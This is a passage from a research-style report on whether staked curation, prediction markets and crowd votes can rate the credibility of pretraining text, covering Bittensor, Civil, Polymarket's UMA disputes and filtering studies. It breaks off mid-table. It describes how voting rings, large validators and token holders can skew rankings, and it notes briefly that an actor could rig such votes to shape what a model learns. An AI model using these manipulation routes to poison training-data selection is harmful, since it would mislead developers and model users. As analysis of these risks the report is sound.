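Kiayias and colleagues studied the ranking itself, using a simplified mathematical model. They defined the correct order as the one produced by counting everyone's opinion equally. They proved that whenever users have unequal stakes, there is some set of posts for which the best one fails to reach the top, even if everyone votes honestly. This partly follows from the definition, since a system that weights people unequally will sometimes produce a different order from one that weights them equally.

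When users have equal stakes, the model always sorts up to 70 posts correctly, but it can fail with more. The limit comes from a rule meant to stop people from voting constantly. Each full-strength vote uses about 2% of a user's voting power, which takes about 2.4 hours to recover. Voting on a post closes after a week, which leaves time for 69 recoveries after the first vote. In a simulation with 300 honest users and 100 posts, only the top three posts were in the right order.

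The researchers then added a ring of 1 to 100 users to the 100 honest ones. Ring members voted only for one post that nobody liked. Once the ring reached a certain size, adding a few more members seriously damaged the ranking. Each member had as much stake as an honest user, so an attacker could not have done the same damage with free accounts. Even so, the simulation shows that a ring can do harm without holding most of the stake if other users spread their votes over many posts.

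### Bittensor and the power of large validators

Bittensor is the closest of these systems to AI development. The network pays people in a currency called TAO for AI work, such as answering prompts or translating text. It is divided into subnets, each with its own task, where "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. A method called Yuma consensus combines the validators' scores to set the miners' pay.

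*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes the rule. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded, and cuts any higher score to that level. It then adds up the scores, weighted by stake. Suppose validators with 60%, 25% and 15% of the stake score a miner 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Validators with only 40% of the stake gave a score above 0.2, so the network cuts the 0.8 and the 0.9 to 0.2.

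| Validators' stakes | Their scores | Highest score allowed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.62 |

The rule is useful when stake is well spread out, because a minority can't inflate the score of a friend's work. But the validator with 60% of the stake can hold any score down. It can't push a score all the way up, because the network doesn't raise the other validators' low scores. However, miners divide a fixed pool of pay, so the validator can benefit its favourite by giving every other miner zero. The network will then cut all their scores to zero, and the favourite will get the whole pool.

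Validators also earn less when they score work above the allowed level. A small validator who was the first to recognise good work would therefore lose income until larger ones agreed.

Lui and Sun collected daily records of 121,567 wallets (accounts that hold TAO) in 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a 51% majority.

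These figures somewhat exaggerate the concentration of voting power because most wallets belong to miners, who don't score anyone's work. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median of 66% of the stake. Some of that stake may also belong to other people who back a validator. But one person can own several wallets, which would make the real concentration higher.

Rewards correlated more strongly with stake than with performance. For validators, the correlation with reward was roughly 0.80 to 0.95 for stake and about 0.50 for performance, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For miners, it was 0.50 to 0.80 for stake and 0.10 to 0.30 for performance. Performance was measured by the network's own scores, which reflect how far the validators agree, so it isn't an independent measure of quality.

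Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison. Their data are public, however. The data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, and the concentration may have changed since.

They propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile, the level that 88% of wallets don't exceed. By their calculation, a majority would then require about 20% of wallets instead of 1% to 2%. This assumes that large holders wouldn't split their stake among many wallets, though they would have a strong incentive to. A cap on each wallet makes fake accounts useful again, which is the problem stake weighting was supposed to solve.

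None of this shows whether staked curators choose good training data. Lui and Sun measured how Bittensor distributes power and money, not whether its output improves a model. To test that, someone would have to train one model on text chosen by staked curators and an otherwise identical model on text chosen by an ordinary quality classifier, then compare the two.

### Civil's attempt to list trustworthy newsrooms

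Civil came closer than any of these projects to a registry of credible news sources. Matthew Iles founded it to support independent journalism, with $5 million from the blockchain company ConsenSys. Newsrooms would apply to join a token-curated registry, and holders of Civil's token, CVL, could challenge any that broke its ethical standards. According to The Block's *Blockchain media startup Civil shuts down* (2020), the Associated Press and *Forbes* signed up early.

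Token holders could appeal a vote to the Civil Council, a group of nine experienced digital journalists and media experts. The council could overturn the vote, but a supermajority of token holders could overrule the council. MEDLab's *Civil*, a short history of the project, explains that someone who staked tokens on a challenge was in effect betting that the council would agree. That gave curators a reason to apply the council's standards instead of guessing how other token holders would vote.

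The project first had to sell its tokens, but the sale fell short. CJR's *Civil's token sale fails to hit target. What now?* (2018) reports that it raised less than $2 million from about 600 buyers, against a minimum target of $8 million. ConsenSys bought more than 80% of the tokens sold, so everyone else together spent less than $400,000. One journalist counted 44 steps to buy tokens, including uploading a passport and passing a quiz on cryptocurrency.

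Civil offered refunds. CoinDesk's *Media Startup Civil Shuts Down* reports that Civil tried again in February 2019 with 34 million tokens. The tokens it gave to newsrooms never had more than a nominal value. Civil closed in June 2020, when it had more than 100 member news organisations. Finance Magnates' *Blockchain Media Startup Civil Shuts, Staff to Join ConsenSys* quotes Iles as saying that the registry still worked but that the company would no longer develop or manage it.

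Civil failed mainly for lack of money. Poynter (2020) reports that ConsenSys had provided almost all of Civil's funding and was laying off staff after the cryptocurrency boom ended. MEDLab adds that Civil could probably have raised the money a few months earlier. The mechanism also contributed, because ordinary readers had to buy and understand a token before they could help judge a newsroom. Vivian Schiller, who ran Civil's non-profit foundation, told Poynter that it was "overcomplicated and hard to explain".

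We can learn much less from Civil's failure about whether token holders can judge journalism. The process rejected some applicants as too commercial or as disguised advocacy groups, so it could catch at least some unsuitable sites. But a token with almost no value can't deter a dishonest vote, and nobody had much reason to attack a list that few people used.

Developers have since found other uses for registries. Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, describes a platform called Flows.wtf that uses registries to decide which projects receive a continuous flow of grant money.

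### Paying for accuracy instead of agreement

Civil's council suggests a way to make stakes depend on expert judgment instead of the majority's opinion. A developer could have experts check a random sample of curators' decisions and fine anyone who voted the wrong way. If the experts checked 5% of decisions and the fine was $1,000, a false vote would cost $50 on average. That would deter a curator from taking a $40 bribe, but not a $100 one. Checking 20% would raise the average cost to $200.

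The fines would have to come from deposits that the curators had put up, and they would work only if the experts were right and hard to bribe. The fines would also limit what the crowd could add, since a curator who knew better than the experts would risk a fine for saying so. But the scheme would save a lot of expert time, since checking 5% of the 11,520 news sites in Lin and colleagues' set would mean examining only 576.

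## Can prediction markets price the credibility of a claim?

Traders in a prediction market earn money by being right, whereas curators in a token-curated registry earn it by agreeing with the majority. Traders earn the most when they are right and everyone else is wrong. This incentive is better for getting accurate ratings, but it is expensive to provide for billions of claims, and it works only if someone can eventually establish whether each claim was true.

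### How a price becomes a probability

A market price can serve as a probability because anyone who thinks it is wrong has a reason to trade. Someone who believes a $1 contract has an 80% chance of paying out expects to profit by buying it at any price below 80 cents. As people with different information trade, the price tends to move towards a level where few of them still want to bet against it.

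A busy market can be good at separating sound evidence from fakes. In October 2024, people traded $44 million on whom an HBO documentary would name as the inventor of Bitcoin. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, compared the price movements with the news. Four fakes, including a supposedly leaked email and a set of end credits, barely moved the prices, while all six true reports moved them. The researchers classified the news with hindsight, and this is only one market, but checking the price would have helped a reader judge the forged credits.

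Polymarket, where this market ran, matches buyers with sellers, so an obscure claim may have no price because nobody wants to take the other side. An automated bookmaker solves this by always offering to trade, using a fund that covers its losses. The standard formula is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold Y "yes" contracts and N "no" contracts,

price of "yes" = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

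The price starts at 50 cents, and the constant b sets how slowly it moves. With b at $10, a trader who wants to raise the price to 80 cents must buy about 13.86 contracts. They cost $9.16 in total, because the price rises with each purchase. The trader makes $4.70 if the claim is true and loses the $9.16 if it is false. In general,

profit = b × ln(new price / old price)

where both prices are for the outcome that turns out to be right.

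Under this rule, traders expect to earn the most by moving the price to the probability they believe is correct. A trader who believes the chance is 80% can expect to make $1.93 by moving the price to 80 cents, compared with $1.67 by stopping at 70 cents or $1.48 by going up to 90 cents.

### What would a billion claims cost?

Each trader starts from the price the previous one left, so their profits add up to b × ln(final price / starting price). The starting price is 0.5 and the final price can't exceed 1, so the bookmaker can lose at most b × ln 2. This is the subsidy a developer would pay for the traders' information.

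At b = $10, the subsidy is at most $6.93 per claim. Pricing one claim from each of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated documents could therefore cost up to $67 billion.

Cutting b to 10 cents would lower the maximum for a billion claims to $69 million, but the trader in the example could then expect to earn only 2 cents. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) costs this kind of checking at $12 an hour. At that rate, 2 cents pays for about six seconds of reading, compared with almost ten minutes for $1.93.

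A small b also makes prices cheap to manipulate. An attacker who raised the price of a false claim from 50 to 90 cents would eventually lose $16.09 at b = $10, but only 16 cents at b = 10 cents. Other traders can profit by pushing the price back down if they notice the change.

Prediction markets often couldn't price a claim's credibility, because most markets attract little attention. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the top 1% of Polymarket's events account for 64% of its trading volume. Even on the 2026 US midterm elections, four out of five markets had fewer than 100 wallets betting, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms*. A claim on an ordinary web page would interest far fewer people than a congressional election.

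### The SCORE test

The best test of markets as credibility ratings comes from science, where researchers can settle a bet by repeating the study. The SCORE programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, published its main results in April 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the programme's 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. Some teams forecast which claims would replicate, and others collected new data to find out.

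Researchers tried to replicate 164 papers, and 49% succeeded, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. The new effects were less than half as large as the originals, with correlations of 0.10 compared with 0.25.

Replication Markets had people forecast whether claims would replicate by trading contracts, and was right 78% of the time. The repliCATS project had groups discuss each claim in a structured way before forecasting, and was right 76% of the time. These figures use each method's best-performing metric, which probably overstates the accuracy of both. If the forecasts covered the same papers, always predicting failure to replicate would have been right about 51% of the time, so both methods clearly added information. The two-point gap is too small to favour markets, so SCORE supports asking informed people for forecasts more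 than it supports having them bet.

A signal with 78% accuracy would make a useful filter for this literature. If it were equally accurate for good and bad papers, it would keep about 38 out of 100 papers that replicate and 11 that don't, raising the share that replicate from 49% to 77%. But in a collection where only 2% of pages are unreliable, about 93% of the pages the same filter removed would be reliable.

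Three automated methods, including a market in which only bots traded, did not predict replication consistently. The Center for Open Science has since run a public competition to improve on them. It scored entries by the average squared gap between forecast and result, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second. Of the claims the second-round models rated in the top fifth, 78% replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth.

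In the third round, which used 41 health claims instead of SCORE's, only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25. The models had been trained on claims from fields where more claims replicated, and many were overconfident. Their progress is still worth following because software can score a billion claims far more cheaply than traders can.

### Markets that mix people and algorithms

Algorithms can also trade against people. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test of this with 97 researchers and software trained on 402 earlier replications. Hanson's rule set the prices, and each researcher received $25 to trade on each study. The test covered 30 SCORE replications whose results were still unpublished, five from each of six fields. Markets with only human traders ran for 15 of them.

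In the table, a final price above 50 cents counts as a prediction that the study would replicate. The error is the average gap between the price and the result, so a constant price of 50 cents would give an error of 0.50.

| Traders | Right out of 30 | Error | Right out of the 15 with a human-only market | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only | 17 | 0.47 | 8 | 0.48 |
| People and algorithms | 16 | 0.45 | 7 | 0.45 |
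| People only | – | – | 9 | 0.44 |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets matched or beat the others in most fields. Mixed markets had a slightly lower average error than the algorithms alone, but their predictions were right barely more often than chance. The algorithms priced all 30 studies between 61 and 76 cents, in effect predicting that every one would replicate, and 17 did.

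Thirty studies are too few to rank the three kinds of market. The algorithms traded using 41 measured features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it appeared, so the experiment doesn't show how well current language models would trade.

### Does replication show that a claim is true?

A successful replication shows that a pattern appears again in new data, but not that the researchers explained it correctly. Repeated surveys might find that people who take vitamins are healthier, even if the vitamins do nothing and healthy people are just more likely to buy them.

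A paper can also be right about an effect's direction but wrong about its size. A language model that learned the original figures from the papers that replicated in SCORE would probably still overestimate many effects. A real effect can also fail to replicate because the replication's sample was too small or because the effect exists only in some populations.

SCORE also tested credibility by having independent analysts rework the data from 100 papers using other reasonable methods, and 74% of the analyses led to the original conclusion. The programme's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a developer shouldn't treat a replication forecast as a general rating of a paper.

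### Who decides what happened?

Most contracts are settled without an experiment. Polymarket settles such contracts through UMA, a separate cryptocurrency system. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a bond, typically $750. The outcome stands unless someone challenges it within a set period by putting down an equal bond. If the parties still disagree, UMA's token holders decide the outcome in a stake-weighted vote, and voters in the minority are fined, as in some token-curated registries.

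Proposed outcomes are rarely disputed. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 159,447 proposed outcomes and 1,604 disputes, or about 1%. Liu and colleagues found that in 54% of 3,323 past votes, voters ruled only that someone had proposed an outcome too early.

But a few large holders can control a vote. Rahman and colleagues found that five wallets held 45.6% of the votes and that 13 held more than 65%, which is enough to decide the result. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. The voters' workload is also growing. They ruled on 230 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook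 Money's *how nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar polymarket disputes*.

In March 2025, voters wrongly settled a Polymarket market with about $7 million in trades as "yes". The market asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April, and the two countries had reached no qualifying agreement. bitbank's *Polymarket、UMAトークンの大口保有者によるガバナンス攻撃に直面* reports that Polymarket acknowledged an attack by a large UMA holder but refused refunds. A filter that relied on the settled price would have marked a false claim as true and accurate news reports as false.

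A few months later, a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July drew more than $200 million in trades. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) recounts how traders proposed and disputed both answers before the vote settled on "no". Many traders accused the voters of manipulation, which UMA's co-founder denied. Everyone could see what Zelensky wore, but the traders disagreed about what counts as a suit, so more evidence would not have helped.

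Disputes over wording have continued. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that in June 2026, traders with $345 million in a market on peace with Iran were arguing over whether an interim agreement was "permanent". Polymarket can issue clarifications after trading begins, and Nechepurenko counted 1,549 of them. Prices before and after a clarification may therefore be for slightly different claims. Web writers define their terms much less carefully than contract writers, so a market on ordinary web claims would probably have more of these disputes.

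Some Polymarket contracts also use a "consensus of credible reporting" to settle bets. The rule is reasonable for betting, but a developer who applied it to a market meant to identify credible sources would already need a list of those sources to settle the market.

### Reforms proposed in 2026

Liu and colleagues propose holding a vote only when voters have staked enough to make cheating unprofitable. Controlling a UMA vote takes 65% of the stake, so

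stake required = attacker's possible gain / 0.65

To protect a market from an attacker who could gain $6.5 million, voters would have to stake at least $10 million. If the attacker's possible gain is all the money still bet on a market, 24 of the 3,029 disputed markets needed a larger stake than UMA's voters had available.

After the vote, anyone could pay a bond to have a trusted reviewer examine it. The reviewer could not reverse the payout but could compensate the losers with the stakes of people who had voted for a wrong outcome. In simulations, the rewards needed to attract enough voters were at most about $120 in 99% of markets, or $480 if checking a claim took each voter about 20 minutes.

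The proof that cheating is unprofitable assumes that someone appeals every manipulated vote, that the reviewer always rules correctly, and that the question has a clear answer. Such an appeal system could have deterred the attack on the mineral deal market, but would have done little for the suit market. The formula also includes only what an attacker could win from bets. If the result decided which pages an AI model learned from, a government or company might accept a financial loss on the vote to influence the model.

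Language models could replace some of the voters. Wen and colleagues gave five models access to web search and asked them to settle 259 disputed markets using information from before the vote ended. The best model agreed with UMA in 89.6% of cases, and the worst in 71.4%. These figures measure agreement with UMA, so a model that correctly answered "no" on the mineral deal would have been marked wrong. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) proposes that AI systems settle the easy cases and pass the hard ones to people.

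Using a model to settle the markets would cut costs, but it would make the credibility signal less independent. If those markets were used to select the next model's training data, that model could learn the first one's mistakes from claims the market had priced as credible.

Polymarket began testing a redesigned system in October 2026. *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that the system uses modular components to settle markets, which should make it easier to replace UMA for some kinds of question.

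### Paying for honesty when nothing settles the claim

No future event will settle whether a historian has judged a king fairly or whether a policy caused a recession. Peer prediction can be used for such claims because it pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's, which doesn't require anyone to know the answer.

Paying raters only for agreement, as token-curated registries do, would reward them for following popular opinion. One solution is to have people rate many pages and subtract the agreement that would occur anyway, measured by how often their ratings of different pages match. Suppose two honest raters each call half of all pages reliable. They agree on 80% of the pages they both rate, but their ratings of different pages match only 50% of the time, so they would earn 80 − 50 = 30 points. Two raters who called every page reliable would earn 100 − 100 =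 0.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a method that needs only one claim. People arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and give their own probability that the claim is true. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, such as 5%. The last forecast, r, then stands in for the truth:

payment = b × [ r × ln(new forecast / old forecast) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − new forecast) / (1 − old forecast)) ]

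This is Hanson's rule averaged over the two possible answers. With b = $10, someone who raises the forecast from 50% to 80% earns $3.31 if the last person says 90% and loses $5.00 if the last person says 30%. The last few people receive a flat fee, because too little information arrives after them to judge their forecasts.

The last forecaster is a good judge because they have seen every earlier forecast and have information of their own. Early forecasters might still try to mislead those who follow, but independent evidence from later forecasters gradually outweighs the attempt. If everyone repeats the starting forecast, no one earns anything.

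Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, so nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof rests on five assumptions:

- Everyone is rational and cares only about average winnings, and everyone knows this.
- Everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely the claim is and what the evidence would mean.
- Different pieces of evidence lead to different forecasts, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones saw.
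- Once the truth is fixed, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
- Everyone's evidence is at least somewhat informative, and nobody's is conclusive.

For web claims, independence is the least realistic assumption, because people tend to check them with the same search engine and the same few pages. If the top result is wrong, each reader will find apparent support for the error, and the market will pay them for agreeing on it. People are also unlikely to share starting beliefs on the political topics where developers most need help.

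The method is expensive too. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many later forecasters are enough to guarantee that one person can't shift the expected final forecast by more than a chosen amount. If each person independently checks the claim and is right 70% of the time, keeping the shift below one percentage point takes 45 later forecasters. If they are right 90% of the time, it takes 11. The formula is conservative, so fewer might be enough in practice. But paying 45 forecasters a flat $1 each would cost more than six times the maximum subsidy of $6.93 for an ordinary market.

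Experiments with peer prediction have had mixed results, and Rahman and colleagues found no deployed market that uses it. They attribute this to the complexity of the methods and their vulnerability to fake accounts and shared sources of information. Someone with many accounts could submit a false forecast early from one account and use the others to confirm it later.

For claims that experts can judge, a developer could instead have them settle a random 1% of markets and cancel the bets in the rest. This would save 99% of the experts' time but wouldn't lower the expected subsidy, because the developer would have to raise b from $10 to $1,000 to keep traders' average earnings the same. The trader in the first example would then have to put up $916 for an expected profit of $1.93.

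## Does filtering pretraining text by crowd signals improve a model?

Hiring people to rate the whole web would cost too much, so developers have relied on votes that people already cast for other reasons, mostly on Reddit and Wikipedia. They use those votes to train software that scores pages nobody has rated. This kind of filtering improves a model when computing power is limited, mainly by removing junk. There is much less evidence that it makes a model more accurate, which is the purpose of a credibility signal.

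### Votes that already choose training text

OpenAI built the training corpus for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). OpenAI did not release this corpus, called WebText, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied an open copy in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. Of its 311,000 domains, 1% supplied 75% of the documents, and the three largest were the BBC, *The Guardian* and the *Washington Post*. The votes therefore favoured well-known publishers, much as a domain rating would, although an upvote may only mean that someone enjoyed the link.

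Reddit links could not supply enough text for larger models, so developers began using the linked pages as examples of good text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish a mixture of WebText, Wikipedia and books from ordinary crawled pages. Meta trained a similar classifier for LLaMA, using pages that Wikipedia articles cite as good examples. A citation is also a kind of crowd signal, since one editor chose the page and others have left it in place.

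*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes another method, perplexity filtering. Developers train a small language model on reference text, such as Wikipedia, and measure how well it predicts each crawled page. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, given the model's predictions. A page with a perplexity of 50 is more like Wikipedia than one with a perplexity of 500. The crowd's role is weaker in this method because Wikipedia's editors wrote the reference text but never judged the crawled pages or anything those pages cite.

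The open corpus DCLM again relied on Reddit votes. Its filter was a classifier trained on highly rated answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a forum for simple explanations, and on OpenHermes 2.5, a set of mostly AI-written instructions and replies. Only pages that scored above a chosen percentile were kept. *Olmo 3* reused both sources in 2025, so Reddit votes still influence new corpora.

Other developers have replaced the crowd with a language model. The developers of the corpus FineWeb-Edu had Llama 3 grade 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a classifier to predict the grades (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, 2025). *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes a newer filter that uses the same grading instructions.

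Crowd-rated examples seem useful for training quality classifiers. *Quality Classifier Comparison*, an online log of experiments, compares classifiers trained on different sets of good examples. Each classifier selected the top 20% of pages from a web corpus to train a small language model. Adding more ELI5 answers improved the results more than adding more OpenHermes examples. Examples from Stack Exchange, another question-and-answer site, did best on one measure, with Wikipedia close behind.

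These results suggest that human explanations make good examples, but they don't show that the votes matter. Testing that would require training one classifier on highly rated ELI5 answers and another on answers that few people liked.

### How a few votes reach billions of pages

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain how a typical quality classifier works:

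1. Software turns each document into a list of numbers that reflects its wording and subject. Their version uses 384 numbers.
2. A simple statistical model learns which numbers distinguish the good examples from an equal number of ordinary pages.
3. The model gives every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the page is to belong with the good examples.
4. The developer keeps the highest-scoring fraction, such as the top 10%.

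The set of ELI5 answers contains 325,000 documents. If a developer used it to filter Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated documents, there would be about 30,000 documents to filter for every example in the set. The Reddit users who voted on the answers would have seen almost none of the documents being filtered.

The score of an ideal classifier is

score = p_good / (p_good + p_web)

where p_good is how common a kind of page is among the good examples and p_web is how common it is in the crawl. Suppose that one kind of page makes up 1% of both. It scores 0.5. Another kind makes up 0.2% of the good examples but only 0.05% of the crawl, so it scores 0.8. The second kind ranks higher although it is five times rarer among the good examples.

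The classifier therefore gives high scores to text with the features that distinguish the good examples. For upvoted explanations, those features probably include a friendly tone, complete sentences and a question at the top. Truth is much harder to detect this way, because a false statement usually contains nearly the same words as a true one. "The vaccine is safe" and "the vaccine is unsafe" would get very similar scores. A classifier can learn something about accuracy only where accurate pages also look different, for example because they cite more references.

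Gururangan and colleagues tested this on news. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description, using the copy of WebText for a third of the good examples. They used it to score about 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that result implies that at any cut-off, the shares of the two groups passing the filter would have differed by no more than about two percentage points.

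The same filter's scores depended strongly on subject and style. Among opinion pieces in American school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by nine points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by five. Articles from schools in wealthier and more urban areas also scored higher. When the filter scored essays from an English exam, the question the student answered predicted the score far better than the examiner's mark did.

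A developer could try to teach a classifier about credibility by changing both sets of examples, taking the good ones from websites that a crowd trusts and the bad ones from distrusted sites that cover the same subjects in a similar style. The classifier could then gain little from tone or topic. But it might learn the names and slogans that distrusted sites use most, and mark down a careful article that discussed the same people. Testing it on websites outside the examples would reveal some of this, but only if those sites also differed in their politics.

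### What filtering gains when computing power is limited

Developers measure text in tokens, which here are fragments of words, unrelated to the digital tokens that curators stake. Training on more tokens takes more computing power, so a developer who can train on only part of a crawl wants the most useful part.

Filtering can greatly reduce the amount of text needed to train a model. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) cites a FineWeb-Edu result in which 38 billion filtered tokens trained a model about as well as 350 billion unfiltered ones. *TBDFiltering* reports that models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did better across eight common tests than models trained on a random selection.

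*FLUX* (2026) allows a rough comparison involving Reddit's votes. It reports results for models with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each trained on 60 billion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, the model trained on DCLM's text scored 31.98%, compared with 29.88% for the model trained on FineWeb, which has no comparable quality classifier. The two corpora also differ in other ways, so the classifier may not account for the whole gap. *FLUX*'s own method scored 32.14%, too close to DCLM's score to show a real difference.

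A second round of filtering helps less. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, took text already selected by DCLM's classifier, applied the classifier again and kept the top 70%. The average score on ten tests rose only from 55.7 to 56.0. On one of them, TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, the score rose from 35.2 to 37.8, but training on 50% more text without the extra filtering also raised it. The researchers trained each model once and used at most 1,000 questions per test, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

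It is unclear why filtering helps if classifiers mostly learn style. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on more and more strictly filtered text. Scores on a school science test generally rose, but most of the stricter filters eventually made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves. This is odd if filtering works by finding text like those examples.

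This happens because the scoring formula favours pages that are unlike the ordinary web. The researchers sorted one set of good examples into ten groups by score. As filtering became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one. The classifier had in effect rejected part of the good set too, and the part it kept was closer to the science test.

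The researchers also tested whether the scores measure cleanliness. Clean text is easier to learn from, so if the scores did, training on high-scoring text should sometimes work better than training on low-scoring text, even when the test uses low-scoring text. This happened with deliberately corrupted documents but not with the classifier's selections. The researchers conclude that the scores are closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

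Most of the known benefit of filtering therefore comes from removing uninformative or badly formatted pages, which cheap software can already do. To help further, crowd ratings would have to improve something that these tests barely measure.

### The argument for not filtering at all

With enough computing power, even the ordinary benefit of filtering may disappear. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on a random pool of about 670 million tokens, drawn from Common Crawl pages collected before 2023, with training on what five filters left of it.

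| Filter | What it keeps | Share of pool kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that software identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these and similar checks | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that are not duplicates and pass DCLM's classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

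The researchers trained models of several sizes on each version, making repeated passes through the text. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, on three collections of fairly clean English text. Testing on these collections should have favoured the filtered versions, since most of the pool wasn't in English.

For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, training on the whole pool never beat the four looser filters. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five filters after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the whole pool. Standard question-and-answer tests showed roughly the same pattern with more noise.

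Large models trained for long enough did better on the whole pool than on text selected by DCLM's filter, even when the filtered set had 100 million tokens instead of 14 million. This weakens the objection that the filter left too little text for a fair comparison.

The researchers also deliberately added junk to the training data. Adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, except when there was eight times as much scrambled text as real text. Even then, the researchers expected the model to catch up with more training. Scrambled text still shows which words appear together, so a model can learn that "France" and "Paris" are connected. Random strings of letters contain no such information, but they did little harm to the larger models.

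These findings are compatible with the gains from filtering. A developer who can process only a tenth of a crawl benefits from choosing the most useful tenth. A developer with enough compute to process the whole crawl many times will run out of new information sooner if it is filtered, and a large enough model can learn from the good pages without being hindered by the bad ones.

Few developers are in the second position. To estimate when filtering would stop helping on a full crawl, Mohri and colleagues tested pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters, this time comparing the pool only with RefinedWeb. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the smallest pool to outperform a model trained on RefinedWeb, three passes through the 2-billion-token pool and ten through the 10-billion-token pool. Extending the trend to a crawl of 240 trillion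 tokens suggests that filtering would stop helping at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training.

That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ operations they give as the best estimate for the largest recent training runs, and ten times the forecast they cite for 2030. If the model trained on the crawl four times, that budget would imply about 170 trillion parameters. The estimate could be far off, because it extrapolates to a crawl 24,000 times larger than any pool they tested. Even so, filtering will probably remain worthwhile for years, although the best filter should become less strict as computing power grows.

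None of the five filters is meant to remove falsehoods, so the study provides little evidence about crowd credibility ratings. Loss is also a poor measure of truthfulness, because learning a popular myth may help a model predict web text. The researchers only kept or dropped pages and did not test down-weighting, which is how a developer would probably use an uncertain rating.

### Where false text is different

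Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false text that looks like good text. They expect a model of any size to learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. They defend unfiltered training by arguing that such text is fairly rare. They searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the right answer. Supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1.

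That is reassuring for world religions and astronomy, two of the subjects they checked. The ratio could be much worse for topics an exam would not cover, such as a quack cure or a rumour about last month's election. Their pool also dates from before 2023, when the web contained much less AI-generated text.

They also work out when a filter should help. In their simplified model, the probability that a language model gives the right answer equals the correct share of the relevant text it trained on. Filtering changes that share to

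new share = c / (c + (1 − c) × w / g)

where c is the correct share before filtering, w is the fraction of wrong documents that the filter keeps, and g is the fraction of correct documents that it keeps. The table applies this to a good credibility filter, which keeps 90% of correct documents and 10% of wrong ones, and to a style filter, which keeps half of each.

| Correct share before filtering | After the credibility filter | After the style filter |
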